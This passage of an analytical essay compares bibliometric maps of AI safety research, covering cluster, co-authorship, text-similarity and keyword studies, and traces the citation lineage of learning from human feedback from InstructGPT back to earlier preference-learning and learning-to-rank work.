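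These explanations imply opposite things about how much credit the alignment community deserves. Counting the citations to "Concrete Problems" from each cluster would help decide between them, but Toner and Acharya don't give those counts. Even those counts wouldn't show why people cited the paper. Toner and Acharya suspect, for example, that many who cited *Mind Children* only wanted to mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for machines.

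### How far the search terms decided the answer

All three source documents came from people concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's list was part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Vika (2018) announced the DeepMind post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The DeepMind post divided technical safety into specification (giving a system the right goals), robustness, and assurance (being able to understand and control it). Toner and Acharya based their three areas partly on this division, treating reward learning as one approach to specification.

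The alignment community's categories therefore helped determine which academic work counted as safety research. The papers in the eight clusters had cited one another before CSET searched for them, so the clusters aren't artificial, but the label came afterwards. A 2004 robotics paper's presence in an "AI safety" cluster is no evidence that its authors considered their work safety research, or that they took their problem from anyone who did. It also doesn't support academia's side in the dispute over credit, since a different set of documents could have left robotics out.

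The DeepMind post listed distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions that differ from its training data, among the problems robustness research should solve. Toner and Acharya left the phrase out because researchers use it in many areas of machine learning. They kept "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", then found that adversarial examples were the dominant topic in robustness. They suggest that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems, but their choice of terms could have produced some of the imbalance.

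A later search supports this suspicion. In 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* listed out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data) among the notable themes in AI safety clusters. None of Toner and Acharya's three robustness clusters is mainly about this. The field could have grown in the meantime, so the omission doesn't prove an error.

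The areas CSET chose also exclude some safeguards that developers now use. No search term refers to classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, or to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Tracing those techniques would require a new search, because their absence from the eight clusters doesn't show whether an earlier literature exists.

Toner and Acharya ask readers to treat the study as "an initial, exploratory look at this area rather than a definitive analysis", and say that many relevant papers are probably in clusters they didn't select.

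### The same map with different keywords

Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, ran a similar search for CSET using 13 terms from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The terms include safety, robustness, privacy, fairness and bias. At least one of them appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14% of the AI papers in CSET's data. They found 18 clusters in which such papers made up at least 25% of the total.

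The August 2021 update had dissolved the original eight clusters, but Toner and Acharya had listed the most similar new cluster for each. Four of the eight replacements, all three robustness clusters and the larger interpretability cluster, are among the 18. None of the reward learning clusters appears. NIST's list has no term for learning from human feedback, so the research nearest to RLHF doesn't qualify as "trustworthy AI" under this search. The search did find clusters on privacy, algorithmic fairness and attacks on face recognition, which the 2022 study didn't include.

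The robustness result is therefore fairly solid. Six of Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters deal with adversarial attacks, though two of those are about fooling face or iris recognition and a third is about face images that blend two people. The place of reward learning in "safety" is less settled, because it depends on who chooses the words used to define the field.

An update to the clusters can also change whether a literature is judged relevant. Toner and Acharya rejected cluster 86537, which had some interpretability papers alongside work on negotiation and English classes. They found no coherent theme in it and estimated that only 15% of it was relevant. Two years later, Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters included its closest match after the update, cluster 71862, whose first key concept is explainable reinforcement learning. Either the update brought a scattered literature together or the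 two clusters have less in common than "closest match" implies.

Toney and Probasco went further than the earlier study by counting which papers the 18 clusters cited most often. *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, which describes a way to explain any classifier's predictions, came first with 4,364 citations. The ten most-cited papers come from three clusters: five from adversarial attacks, three from interpretability and two from federated learning, a way to train a model on data that stays on separate devices. Toney and Probasco consider these ten the most influential publications for research on trustworthy AI.

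Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples and Zeiler and Fergus's paper on image-recognition networks are not among the ten, although both were among the most cited in 2022. The tenth paper has only 2,288 references from the clusters, far fewer than the 6,000 citations Goodfellow and colleagues' paper already had. All ten listed papers contain at least one of the NIST terms, but neither missing paper has one in its title. If Toney and Probasco ranked only papers with a NIST term, as their description suggests, these two were left out because of their wording. A list like this can't be used to rank who contributed most.

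The word "safety" is a particularly poor guide. AI papers that use it appear in 9,120 clusters, compared with 958 for "fairness". Toney and Probasco's earlier work found that many such papers are about using AI for some other kind of safety, such as checking whether cyclists wear helmets. They suggest that safety, reliability and robustness have become general aims across AI research, while terms such as "fairness" refer to more specific fields. If so, much academic work on making models reliable has no cluster of its own, and a search for safety clusters will undercount it.

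### Counting articles instead of clusters

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) avoids this difficulty by classifying individual articles. According to its account of the method, staff wrote labelling rules, mostly based on keywords, and kept the rules with at least 74% precision. They applied these rules to a large set of articles and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. ETO uses a deliberately broad definition of AI safety and warns that the classifier sometimes labels irrelevant articles as AI safety research.

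The 2024 analysis found about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with annual output up 315% over the period. A year later, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with annual output up 312%. In both analyses, safety made up about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing quickly too. In the later analysis, safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

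These totals can't be compared directly with CSET's cluster studies, because each search had its own idea of what it was counting:

| Source | What counts | Amount found | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | All papers in eight clusters chosen by keyword and by hand | 15,197 papers | Under 1% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | English-language articles that a classifier marks as AI safety, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 articles | About 2% |
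| Toney and Probasco | AI papers with a NIST term in the title or abstract, 2010–2021 | 322,209 papers | 14% |

The highest share is more than 14 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from the definitions, though the periods also differ, and Toney and Probasco say that their keyword set is flawed and meant only for finding clusters. Similar totals can also mislead. *Who cares about trust?*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), notes that Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters held 29,858 articles from the previous five years, very close to its own count of 30,000 safety articles at the time. It calls this a very rough comparison because the two definitions only partly overlap. The 18 clusters include much work on privacy, and ETO's classifier can pick up a safety article from any cluster.

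In its latest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation. That is 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles. China follows with 6,772, or 12%. The American share was 40% in the 2024 analysis and 30% in the 2025 one, but it may not really have fallen that much. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that the new edition uses more accurate records of authors' affiliations, and many articles have no such record.

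The list of companies with the most safety articles includes Microsoft with 326, IBM with 241, and the engineering firm Robert Bosch with 93. The tenth company has only 76, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Both make widely used frontier models, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the InstructGPT paper, so the number of articles a company publishes is evidently a poor measure of its part in developing safeguards. ETO cautions that companies may never write up some of their research, and that it can't tell how much is missing.

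### Why the present map is harder to use for tracing

The map has changed a good deal since these studies. Toney and Probasco worked with more than 120,000 clusters, while the December 2023 version had over 85,000 (CSET, 2023). Both versions relied on citations alone. The December 2025 version has nearly 92,000 clusters and is the first to combine citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts.

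The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that the old method could put articles on wildly different subjects in one cluster simply because one had cited another. Adding text should separate such articles, which makes the map better for finding research on a given topic. But the new clusters don't correspond one-to-one with the old ones, so Toner and Acharya's table of closest matches won't lead a reader to the right place in the current map. Readers have to search again to find where "Concrete Problems" or the reward learning papers now belong.

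The change makes it harder to trace influence between papers that use different terms. Suppose an alignment researcher writes about "corrigibility", and a machine learning researcher later cites that paper and takes up the idea under the name "interruptibility". The two papers may share few words, so the new method is less likely to group them than one based on citations alone.

ETO's treatment of unstable links could also hide borrowing between fields. ETO runs the clustering algorithm five times and ignores a citation link in the final clustering if the two papers land in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. This stops papers from moving between clusters at random. But a machine learning paper's reference to an alignment paper may fail this test, because most of each paper's other links tie it to its own field. The final clusters can then make the two fields look more separate than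 their reference lists do.

A search of the map for AI safety will also return clusters that are mostly about something else. According to ETO, the filter accepts any cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles count as AI safety, whereas Toner and Acharya required 40% after reading a sample. Since April 2026, a language model has written each cluster's title and summary from keywords and the titles of ten central papers. These are convenient for browsing, but a cluster with "safety" in its title still needs a manual check like Toner and Acharya's.

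The clusters became easier to obtain in July 2026, when ETO released a dataset that lists the papers in each cluster and, for the leading papers, the number of citations from within the cluster. The dataset doesn't include each paper's references, so researchers who want to follow a technique from paper to paper need to get the reference lists elsewhere.

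## What have other maps of the safety literature measured?

Other researchers have mapped AI safety research without following references, by recording who writes papers together, comparing the wording of documents, or counting the papers that use a given term. These methods avoid some of the problems with citations, but they don't link later work to the earlier work it cites. The studies described here also map whole fields, and none of them traces a single technique, such as RLHF, back to its sources.

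### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues: four general AI and machine learning conferences, five language-processing outlets, and three conferences on AI ethics or secure machine learning. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords had false positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

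They then scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. They scored authors the same way and linked co-authors in a network. Of the 20,690 authors, the network includes only the 4,564 with at least two papers in the collection.

The paper's main finding is that 83.1% of co-authorship ties fall within safety or within ethics. It describes these as ties between people who work exclusively on one subject, but that can't be quite right. It counts an author as purely safety only if all of that author's papers are about safety, and the same goes for ethics. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author could therefore never have written a paper together, yet 26.5% of the safety group's ties lead outside it.

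The percentages fit a split into two camps. Of every 1,000 ties involving someone in the safety camp, 735 stay inside it and 265 leave. If those 265 are also the 31.8% of the ethics camp's ties that leave it, the ethics camp has about 568 internal ties. The share of all ties that stay inside a camp is then (735 + 568) / (735 + 568 + 265), or 83.1%. This arithmetic assumes there are only two groups, although 51% of the authors in the network had mixed scores. The percentages probably count each of those authors in whichever camp their papers leaned towards.

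Co-authors also tend to get the same label automatically, because any paper they share counts towards both their scores. Some of the 83.1% would therefore appear even if researchers ignored field when choosing collaborators. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes this automatic agreement, so the comparison doesn't correct for it.

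The abstract also claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller repeat this in the version published in July 2026, but the table with these results is about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected people in the network and has little to do with which field they work in.

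The distances between authors also suggest a modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers.

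### Why they avoided citations and preprints

Roytburg and Miller wanted to measure active collaboration, and a joint paper is good evidence of that. They rejected citation data for its "noise, imperfect signals of intellectual reception, and directionality". The first two objections apply just as much to tracing where a technique came from. Directionality, however, is a reason to use citations for that purpose, because tracing a technique requires knowing which work drew on which, and co-authorship doesn't show that.

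Co-authorship also misses borrowing between people who haven't worked together, such as when an engineer copies a training method from a paper by people she has never met. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network leaves this out. Even when two people have written a paper together, their co-authorship doesn't show which of them supplied the idea.

The study excluded preprints on arXiv, the server where AI researchers commonly post papers before publication, for three reasons. Preprints haven't been peer reviewed, so they may misrepresent who takes part in the field. Many later appear at conferences, so including them would count them twice. And the only practical way to find all the relevant ones would be to follow links outwards from known papers, which would select papers for being connected. The last reason is strong in a study of how connected a field is. But the exclusion removes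 work that researchers posted online and never took to a conference, which matters a great deal for the alignment community.

Academic machine learning safety and the alignment community both fall on the safety side of their map, so their divide isn't the one in the dispute over credit either. The safety keywords include "corrigibility" and "power-seeking", which are typical of alignment writing, and "out-of-distribution" and "adversarial testing", which are common in academic machine learning. A wide gap between safety and ethics doesn't show how much the two groups of safety researchers collaborate.

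In their background section, Roytburg and Miller write that research on alignment, control and interpretability emerged from the agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They can't test this with their network, because it starts four years after that paper. The claim looks doubtful for interpretability, because the most-cited interpretability paper in CSET's clusters came out in 2014, two years before "Concrete Problems".

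A shortage of joint papers also doesn't show how two groups regard each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which people engage with the tensions between safety and ethics: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Any of the first three could produce few joint papers. People who openly attack one another's work must be reading some of it, but a co-authorship map would show them as no closer than people who had never heard of each other.

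### Comparing the wording

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) maps Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers together. The study predates ChatGPT, so it describes an earlier state of the field. But it covers the alignment community's own forum, which Roytburg and Miller's corpus leaves out, and it can place posts on the map even if they have no references.

They used a language model called SPECTER to turn each document's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which serve as its coordinates. Documents about similar things should get similar coordinates. They then sorted the documents with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is as close as possible to the average of its group. They increased the number of groups until adding more brought little improvement, and settled on five. Finally, they reduced the 768 coordinates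 to two to draw the map.

They named the groups after skimming the articles and looking at who wrote most of them:

- Agent alignment deals with systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning.
- Alignment foundations tries to establish the basic concepts of the field.
- Tool alignment deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
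- Value alignment tries to work out what people want and stop AI systems from acting against it.

The forum posts and papers formed a continuum, but the mix varied by subject. Most work on alignment foundations appeared on the Alignment Forum, and this group of work was largely disconnected from the more applied work on agents and tools. Kirchner and colleagues placed most of the field's seminal work in the foundations group. If applied researchers had taken ideas from it, many of their sources would be forum posts.

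RLHF doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups because it has something in common with agent, tool and value alignment. A map of fields can therefore divide the earlier work that led to a technique among several groups, so that no group looks like the technique's origin.

### What wording can and can't reveal

Text similarity can find a connection that no citation records. In the earlier seven-paper example of main paths, the alignment group's work B dropped out of the history because D didn't cite it. If B and D discuss the same idea in similar words, a text map would still put them close together, which would give a historian a reason to look for contact between their authors. The method also works for documents that are too new to have been cited.

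It can't show direction, because the distance between two documents is the same from either end. For positions x and y, the usual distance is:

d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The sum runs over all 768 numbers and is the same if x and y are swapped, so it can't show which document came first. Publication dates can, but they don't show whether the later document drew on the earlier one. Suppose a forum post appears in March and a similar conference paper in September. The paper may draw on the post, both may draw on a talk from the previous year, or the two may have been written independently. The idea may even have started with the paper, which then spent six months in peer review. The two documents would have the same positions on the map in all four cases.

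The comparison isn't fully independent of citations either. SPECTER takes account of documents linked by citation as well as a document's own text, according to *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025). If SPECTER and a citation map both place two papers close together, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate methods would be.

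Writing style may also affect the positions. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a forum summary of the project, lists formatting differences between forum posts and papers as a remaining source of bias. A commenter pointed out that one direction on the map closely followed the difference between academic and forum writing, and worried that clustering in two dimensions had lost information. Kirchner and colleagues replied that they had clustered in all 768 dimensions. This answers the worry about lost information, but style can also affect positions in the full 768 dimensions, so a post and a paper with the same idea may end up further apart than two papers would.

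### The decline that wasn't there

Kirchner and colleagues' first results showed alignment papers on arXiv becoming less common after 2020. They suspected a fault in their collection and discovered that many of the reading lists they had used to find papers dated from 2020 or earlier, and that nobody had updated them.

To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to tell alignment articles from the work those articles cite. They ran it on the papers in arXiv's AI category and added those that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the decline turned into rapid growth. The new papers also filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment, so part of the apparent separation between theory and practice had come from an out-of-date reading list. They redrew the map with the additions and found the five groups still in distinct regions, but didn't rerun the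 clustering.

The classifier is useful for finding more alignment papers but not the earlier work they drew on, because its examples of non-alignment research were works that alignment researchers had cited. If an alignment researcher had borrowed a training method from a robotics paper and cited it, that paper would have been used to train the classifier on what to exclude.

### Counting papers by search term

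A simpler approach is to search a database for certain words and count the results. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their queries in Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, then used the same queries in the other two databases. They found a large increase in research from 2015, with interpretability contributing the most.

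The largest numbers of technical safety papers appeared in *Expert Systems with Applications* (249) and *IEEE Access* (237). Common keywords included "fuzzy systems" (929 papers) and "genetic algorithms" (738). This engineering literature is much older and more general than the one Kirchner and colleagues mapped.

No query targeted learning from human feedback. The closest was for value alignment, but it also required the words "artificial" and "ethics", so a technical paper on learning a reward from human judgements would not have counted if it never mentioned ethics. Juric and colleagues warn that much interesting work appears only as preprints, or in blogs and their comments, and that MIRI, a research institute in the alignment community, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. They suggest that this makes people more likely to reinvent ideas. If so, similar ideas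 in two places are weaker evidence of borrowing than they would be in a field that published everything.

In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) used a narrower search. They looked in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. More than 80% dated from 2020 or later. Roman Yampolskiy was the most prolific author, with 25 publications. His employer, the University of Louisville, also had 25, tying with Oxford for the most of any institution. Google and DeepMind had seven each. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the twenty institutions listed.

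The most-cited publication in this collection, an article on independent audits of AI, had 104 citations. Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples has far more citations but isn't on the list, presumably because its title and abstract use neither phrase. The twenty most-cited publications include a review of batteries for aircraft and an explainable-AI framework with the acronym SAFE-AI. None of the twenty is about RLHF or training a model to resist attacks.

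The collection shows who has adopted the phrase "AI safety" in indexed publications, but not whose work made AI systems safer. Azmi and colleagues also report that technical and governance research cross-reference each other less than 10% of the time, but they don't explain how they measured this. They give their citation total as 3,971 in a table and 6,071 in the text, and the lower figure fits their average of 6.53 citations per paper.

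### Different databases, different founders

A preliminary co-authorship map by a group of social science doctoral students gives a very different picture of the companies. The students chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark works and checking their selection against reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a list of the best posts on LessWrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers, but universities were more central to the network because the companies' researchers mostly wrote with one another.

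The choice of documents accounts for much of the difference between these maps:

| Study | Documents | What it measures | Who or what stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three general databases, up to 2019 | Use of search terms | Engineering journals |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum and arXiv | Similar wording | Alignment researchers |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus, up to June 2025 | Use of two phrases | Yampolskiy, Louisville and Oxford |
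| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve venues, 2020–2025 | Joint papers | A few well-connected authors |
| Doctoral students' map | 200 hand-picked papers | Joint papers | Universities and three AI companies |

"Concrete Problems" is one of the 200 hand-picked papers, but Roytburg and Miller's corpus can't include it because it is a preprint from 2016. The choice of corpus can therefore favor one account of where safety techniques came from, even if the researcher does every later step correctly. Someone who wanted to credit academia could choose conference proceedings and never encounter the paper, while someone who wanted to credit the alignment community could begin with that community's reading lists and find it near the start of the history.

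A specialised archive can exclude the earlier work behind a technique in the same way. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) draws on the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Topic modelling removed papers on clearly different subjects, and 497 of the remaining 790 were judged, from a reading of their titles and abstracts, to focus on alignment. This is a sensible way to study how language researchers use the term. But CSET found the older literature on reward learning mainly in robotics, so someone who looked for the origins of RLHF in this archive alone would probably date them too late.

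Even with an agreed set of documents, somebody has to decide which authors count as academics. One reader of the doctoral students' map objected that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students replied that fellows might also list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. A paper from an alignment programme can then look like university research. Authors with more than one affiliation across their papers made up fewer than 10% of those on the map, but over 60% of those who did most to connect the network. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career. A count that sorts papers by affiliation would credit their ideas to academia or to industry depending on where they worked when each paper came out.

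## Where do the references behind learning from human feedback lead?

RLHF is a good technique to trace by hand, because its developers published their reference lists and often explained what they had taken from earlier work. In RLHF, people compare several of a language model's answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers were still using RLHF in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) offers a simpler variant that skips the reinforcement learning but still learns from people's choices between answers.

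The main trail runs through four papers by researchers at OpenAI, the oldest with co-authors from DeepMind:

- Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips.
- Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to language models that continued stories and summarised articles.
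- Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and more careful labelling to get better summaries.
- Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT.

### Back from InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues name the main sources of their method directly: "Our methodology follows that of Ziegler et al. (2019) and Stiennon et al. (2020)". This is about as strong as evidence from a reference gets, because it identifies a method they used. Four of them had also worked on the 2020 paper, so they knew what they were reusing. That makes these self-citations the most trustworthy links in the trail, although self-citations are often suspect.

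"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" cites the 2017 paper for the history of RLHF, which it describes as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games". Its discussion section cites the same paper again to explain the motive for the work, which is part of a research programme to align AI systems with human intentions. A citation graph would record both mentions as a single arrow.

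InstructGPT also cites a 2021 Alignment Forum post by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Ouyang and colleagues recommend it as recent research on whether good behaviour carries over to tasks that people haven't supervised. The post isn't a source of the method, which was already two years old by 2021.

One step further back, Stiennon and colleagues write "We follow the works of" two 2019 teams, one led by Ziegler and the other by Florian Böhm, so these are again citations of a method used. But they credit the reward model to a different field, information retrieval. They write that their "reward modeling approach was developed in prior work on learning to rank", which trains search engines to put results in a useful order. Their references for it go back to 1989 and include work that treats people's clicks as feedback. They cite the 2017 paper only as part of "a related line of research" on agents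 in simulated environments, which makes it sound like a comparison.

That description is hard to take literally. Christiano was the first author in 2017 and led the team behind the 2020 summarisation paper, and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers. Two years later, four of the 2020 authors helped write the InstructGPT paper, which treats the 2017 work as the origin of RLHF. Perhaps the 2020 team thought readers would care more about search engines than about Atari. Authors can evidently understate how much they drew on earlier work, even in the sentence where they cite it.

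Stiennon and colleagues also write that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their methods. They cite nothing for this statement, so this motive doesn't appear in a citation graph.

Ziegler and colleagues credit the 2017 work more directly, writing "Following Christiano et al. (2017), we ask human labelers to pick" the best of several responses. They cite it for a method they used, and three of the 2017 authors were on their team. To explain their motive, they argue that learning from human preferences in language matters for both capability and safety. For safety, they cite amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, three proposals for keeping advanced AI under human guidance even when people can't easily check its work. They use none of these proposals in their experiments.

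They also mention "a long history" of learning rewards from people through interaction, but cite nothing for the older part of that history. Riad Akrour and W. Bradley Knox, whose work is prominent in the 2017 references, appear in none of the three later lists, so anyone who traces citations only one step back from InstructGPT will miss them.

The four papers also allow a small test of main path analysis. Each one cites all the earlier ones, which gives six links and four routes from the 2017 paper to InstructGPT. The search path count gives a weight of 2 to the links 2017→2019 and 2020→2022, and a weight of 1 to the other four. The main path is the chain through all four papers, which has a total of 5, while no other chain has more than 3. It matches the order in which the authors say they followed one another's methods. However, this case favours the method, which tends to pick long chains,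 because the longest chain happens to be the right one.

### What the 2017 authors credited

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while training an agent to maximise it. With 700 comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

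"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claims little originality for its basic method. It says that other researchers had already considered learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it, and that its algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. It also says that its way of asking people for feedback closely follows Wilson et al. (2012).

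Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as scale. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, and his method assumed that the reward was a linear function of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-coded features. They also asked people to compare short clips instead of whole runs, and so gathered about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Wilson's team had used feedback simulated from their own statistical model instead of feedback from real people.

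Other well-known forerunners have smaller roles. Christiano and colleagues compare their work with TAMER, which also learned a reward function from live feedback, but in "much simpler settings". They present inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative for tasks that a person can demonstrate, but point out that it doesn't directly apply to behaviour that people can't easily demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They add that their work could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework in which a person and a robot play a game to maximise the person's reward. Here they relate two ideas without claiming that one came from the other.

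*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER and active reward learning (2014) as academic forerunners, and the 2017 paper cites all three. But the post names neither Akrour nor Wilson, whose methods the 2017 team say they followed. Active reward learning, from a paper by Daniel and colleagues, resembles the way the 2017 team chose which clips to show people, a step that made performance worse on some tasks in the team's own tests. The post is right that universities did relevant work first, but it leaves out the best examples for RLHF.

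Even "follows" is ambiguous. The team may have built on Akrour's papers, or they may have had the idea themselves and found the papers later. A related-work section can read the same either way. Much of their wording describes resemblance. They call their clip comparisons "very similar" to Wilson's and their choice of clips "similar" to Daniel's. Ziegler's sentence is firmer evidence of borrowing because it introduces a step in the procedure.

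There was also some personal contact with the older field. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who co-wrote one of the references, a 2016 paper on inverse reinforcement learning from scores, read drafts of the 2017 paper. This appears only in the acknowledgements, which a citation graph doesn't include.

Later papers give different accounts of the 2017 work by Christiano's team. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, says the team "proposed a framework" for learning rewards from preferences. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes the same work as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning, which is closer to the 2017 paper's own account. Someone who reads only the benchmark could easily think Christiano's team invented the whole approach.

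### Comparing the equations

The equations provide a check that doesn't depend on how authors phrase their debts. Christiano and colleagues predict the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as:

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for each clip. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is about 73%. Ziegler and colleagues use the same formula with four answers in place of two clips:

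P(answer b preferred) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

Stiennon and colleagues go back to two options and write the probability as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is equivalent to the 2017 formula, because dividing the top and bottom of that formula by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The match would make sense if each team took the formula from the one before, but the formula is much older than any of their papers. Christiano and colleagues identify it as the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper, and compare it to the Elo system for rating chess players. A specialist in learning to rank could have known it without reading anything about robots. The equations therefore don't show whether the reward model in the 2020 paper came from the 2017 paper or from research on search engines.

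A shared unusual feature would be better evidence, because two teams are unlikely to arrive at it separately. The 2017 method had such a feature. To allow for mistakes, it assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The 2019 and 2020 teams give formulas with only the standard part, without the adjustment that would have identified where it came from.

RLHF for language models also has a second important formula, which the 2017 method lacks:

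R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives the answer a probability of π(y|x), while the original model gives it ρ(y|x). The second term lowers the reward when the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the original model does, and β sets the strength of this penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, their model produced repetitive nonsense.

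They introduce the penalty with the words "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)". The 2017 paper by Natasha Jaques and colleagues used rewards based on music theory, and the 2019 one learned from people's reactions in dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues also cite the 2019 paper for the penalty. This part of RLHF therefore didn't come from Christiano's paper. An account that traces RLHF only to preference learning in robotics omits the penalty, which keeps the language model's output readable.

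### Counting the 2017 references two ways

The reference list of the 2017 paper has 45 entries: 24 conference papers, seven journal articles, two workshop papers, a doctoral thesis, three books, a magazine article and seven preprints. The counts below are original and don't come from a published study. They use two rules for deciding which references are academic:

- **By place of publication.** A reference is academic if the list gives a journal, a conference, a workshop, a university thesis or a university press. Preprints, magazines and books from other publishers are not academic.
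- **By people and motive.** A reference belongs to the alignment side if Christiano and colleagues cite it for concerns about misaligned AI. It also does if any author named in the list wrote one of the works cited for that reason, or co-wrote the 2017 paper. Everything else is academic.

The second rule uses authors' names because reference lists don't give their employers. *Superintelligence*, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and an article by Stuart Russell in *Scientific American* meet the rule's test for motive. Six other works qualify only because of who wrote them.

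| Rule | Academic | Not academic | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of publication | 35 | 10 | 78% |
| People and motive | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Motive alone | 42 | 3 | 93% |
| Academic under both main rules | 29 | 16 | 64% |

The two main rules disagree about 13 of the 45 references and give almost the same share only by coincidence. Six of the 13 are academic by place but on the alignment side by people, including *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published, and the conference paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell co-wrote. The other seven, five preprints and two books from commercial publishers, have no authors on the alignment side.

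Several cases are doubtful:

- **Preprints.** A preprint may later appear at a conference. Counting all seven as academic raises the share by place from 78% to 93%.
- **Workshops and the thesis.** These often get less outside review than conference papers. Leaving out all three lowers the share by place to 71%.
- **Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior*.** This is a theoretical work on how people choose, but the list gives a commercial publisher. Counting it as academic raises the share by place to 80%.
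- **"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning".** Russell co-wrote it in 2000, sixteen years before his magazine article, so his later concerns may have had nothing to do with it.
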